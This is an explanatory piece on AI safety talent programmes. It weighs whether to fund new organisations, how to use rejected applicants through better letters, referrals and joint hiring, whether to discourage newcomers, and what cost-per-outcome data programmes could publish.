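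Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, agrees that many more people should found organisations but finds Kidd's reasons weak. He argues that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already absorb many more people if employing them were the only goal, though he thinks the results would often be bad. Donors may keep funding a nonprofit that does useless work, whereas a business that makes something useless loses its customers. Founders in AI safety therefore need an unusually good understanding of the problem, and Habryka would want them to demonstrate it by publishing their ideas or working under someone who already has that understanding.

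Habryka expects that young people encouraged to found something will mostly build training environments for AI models and sell them to the large companies. He guesses that this makes matters worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more such start-ups within a year or two.

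Kidd's count gives some reassurance about harm so far, but a harmless organisation can still achieve nothing. Founders and funders may need different attitudes to risk. A funder with 50 projects can accept that 45 will fail, while a founder has only one project and may lose several years' work.

New organisations also need experienced staff, and may take them from existing ones. Suppose a founder raises money for eight posts and recruits two senior researchers, each of whom was supervising three people elsewhere. The new organisation can take on six juniors, but the researchers' old employers can supervise six fewer. The field can supervise no more juniors than before, and has two new senior vacancies. It would gain capacity if the founder could also supervise people or if the two senior researchers came from outside the field.

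Funders who want more founders should therefore ask where a new organisation's senior staff will come from, as well as what it will do. MATS's Incubation track partly addresses Habryka's concern about judgement, because at least one member of each team must have done safety-relevant research or shown research ability in some other way. Its first residents start in early 2027.

### Making use of rejected applicants

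Programmes spend a lot of time assessing people they don't take, then make little use of what they learn. A rejected applicant who collected rejection letters from 26 organisations sorts those turned down into four groups: those who only just missed a place, those who need more preparation, those who applied to the wrong track, and those unlikely to succeed even with training. Most of the letters tell all four groups to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, whose courses many recipients have probably already taken.

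A few programmes do much more for applicants they reject. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach on its bootcamps. Horizon invites the best people it rejects from its Career Accelerator to a free workshop in Washington, gives them $400 in credit for reviews of their applications, and puts them on lists of promising candidates.

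Nobody seems to have tested whether better rejection letters change what people do next. A large programme could find out by randomly sending each rejected applicant one of two versions and comparing how many people in each group got a place somewhere within a year. This would be easier to justify than a lottery for places, because it would affect only the advice people receive.

Spending ten minutes on personal feedback for each of the 2,077 people who received no offer from MATS in Summer 2026 would take about 350 hours of staff time. Writing only to the 393 who had reached a work test or interview would take about 65 hours. Some employers also worry that detailed feedback could expose them to claims of unlawful discrimination. Sending one message to everyone rejected at the same stage, describing the common features of strong answers and of weak ones, would avoid most of the work and some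 of the risk.

#### Referrals and shared applicant pools

Referrals between programmes could fill places that would otherwise stay empty. If a governance fellowship has three spare places and another programme wanted to take 20 more people but didn't have room for them, the second could refer some of them to the first. When every programme is full, though, referrals change who gets in without increasing the total.

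The main obstacle to sharing applicants' scores is that organisations want different things. After a technical hiring round at a large company failed, the person who ran it found that the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which their combined score had hidden. Programmes with different mentors and subjects would probably agree even less. Sharing the evidence behind a score, such as a work test or a reference, would be more useful than sharing the score.

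Applicants must also consent to having their data shared, but employers can ask for this on the application form. One applicant who agreed to share their data in hiring rounds run by Impact Ops, which many AI safety employers have used for recruitment, received invitations to apply for other jobs. Talent Commons, the database that Kairos is piloting, would extend this kind of sharing to many programmes. Applicants should be able to share their results without revealing that they were rejected, which could put off the next employer.

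#### Joint hiring rounds

Employers could save time for applicants and themselves by sharing the first round of hiring. Suppose five organisations each want an operations manager, and the same 200 people apply to all of them. If each application takes four hours, the applicants spend 4,000 hours in total. A joint first round would reduce this to 800 hours, and the employers would read 200 applications instead of 1,000. Each employer could still hold its own interviews.

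Mistakes in a joint round also do more harm. If five employers assess a good candidate separately, one may notice what the others missed, but a mistake in the joint round excludes that person from all five jobs. The employers could reduce the harm by using the joint round only to remove clearly unsuitable people and letting each employer pick a few of the remaining candidates. Joint hiring is easiest for jobs such as finance and operations, which require similar skills everywhere, and hardest for research posts that depend on one team's agenda.

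### Whether to keep recruiting newcomers

If places are scarce, programmes could discourage people who are unlikely to get in. Habryka recommends telling people as early as possible when something isn't going to work out. He fears that rejected applicants who have built their identity around joining the field will learn to imitate whatever programmes reward, which would make good candidates harder to recognise. He compares this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and give higher grades.

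In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd answers that programmes can attract a wide range of people and still apply strict standards at later stages, and that most smart people are not yet working on AI safety. He has felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar at MATS. That doesn't fully answer Habryka, because applicants can distort a selection process without complaining. Recruiters report CVs that match the advertisement too closely to be genuine, which fits Habryka's account, though AI tools would have made such CVs more common anyway.

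The larger problem with discouraging people early is that nobody can reliably tell who will succeed. The forum writer LawrenceC collected ratings in which a senior researcher compared earlier and later judgements of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Of the two researchers who did best, one had at first seemed only somewhat above average and the other below average.

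Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes reports the opposite experience and has never seen a participant from the lowest-rated tenth turn out to be among the best tenth. But the lowest tenth of a group of 15 is only one or two people, so such surprises would be rare even if the ratings were poor. The same person guesses that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a larger pool is valuable even when most of the extra applicants fail, because it may contain one more exceptional person.

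A warning about the odds of acceptance will deter both weak and strong applicants, and its value depends on what share of each it deters. Suppose 2,000 people would apply without a warning, 200 of them strong. If the warning deters 40% of the weak applicants and 10% of the strong ones, the programme loses 720 weak applicants and 20 strong ones. At two hours per application and five minutes per review, applicants save 1,480 hours and reviewers about 62. Losing even one exceptional researcher could easily outweigh those savings. Almost everyone would benefit from a warning that discouraged only people with no realistic chance.

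Programmes could publish the odds at each stage, examples of successful applications, and the range of backgrounds among those admitted, which would help people judge their own chances better than a general warning does. Time estimates should also cover the whole process. MATS said that applying for Autumn 2026 takes "only" one to two hours, but one admitted applicant recorded 35 to 40 hours. Both figures may be accurate, since most applicants never reach the later stages, but people need to know both before they start.

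Recruiters could also be more specific about whom they want. A campaign aimed at experienced managers, security specialists or people eligible for government posts could help fill vacant jobs, while spending the same money on another general appeal to students would mostly add to the number of fellowship applicants. General appeals still make sense for introductory courses, which can take more people at little cost and let them find out whether the work suits them.

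### What data would allow a comparison

By one estimate, donors have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programmes. The audit of 17 programmes found that only one had published its full cost per outcome and none had defined its measures of success before a cohort began. Without such figures, funders can't tell whether to spend their next million dollars on fellows, research managers or a new organisation.

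| Strategy | What organisations should publish |
|---|---|
| More fellowship places | Distinct applicants, including how many applied before; hours of supervision per fellow; jobs held after 18 months, out of everyone who took part |
| Training for scarce roles | Which posts participants filled, how long those posts had been empty, and how many people participants now supervise |
| New organisations | Jobs that still exist after three years; where senior staff came from; how many organisations closed |
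| Referrals and better letters | How many rejected applicants found a place elsewhere within a year, compared with those who got no referral or an ordinary letter |
| Candid recruitment | Applications before and after the change, and how many people met a standard set in advance |

Employers hold some of the most useful information. At the moment of hiring, they could record who else was in the final group and what they would have done if their first choice had not applied. That takes a few minutes, and it would help show whether a programme added a worker or only changed who got the job. A simple measure would be:

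cost per added worker = cost per participant ÷ (increase in chance of working in the field × share of those jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty)

Suppose a fellowship costs $30,000 per person and raises each participant's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, and a quarter of the resulting jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. Each added worker then costs $600,000. If a residency costs $220,000 per person and raises that chance by 50 points, and 80% of the resulting jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, each added worker costs $550,000. On these invented figures, the residency is slightly better value, even though it costs about seven times as much per person. This calculation leaves out differences in the quality of people's work, which may matter more than the number of people.

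A programme does not need a large budget to be evaluated well. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. Kidd points out that it had more reason to do this than better-funded programmes because its fundraising was weak. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application.

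Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He doubts that outside evaluators would do better, because judging the value of safety research takes expertise that grantmakers struggle to hire. If Coefficient Giving published its investigations with confidential details removed, others could check the reasoning without repeating the work.
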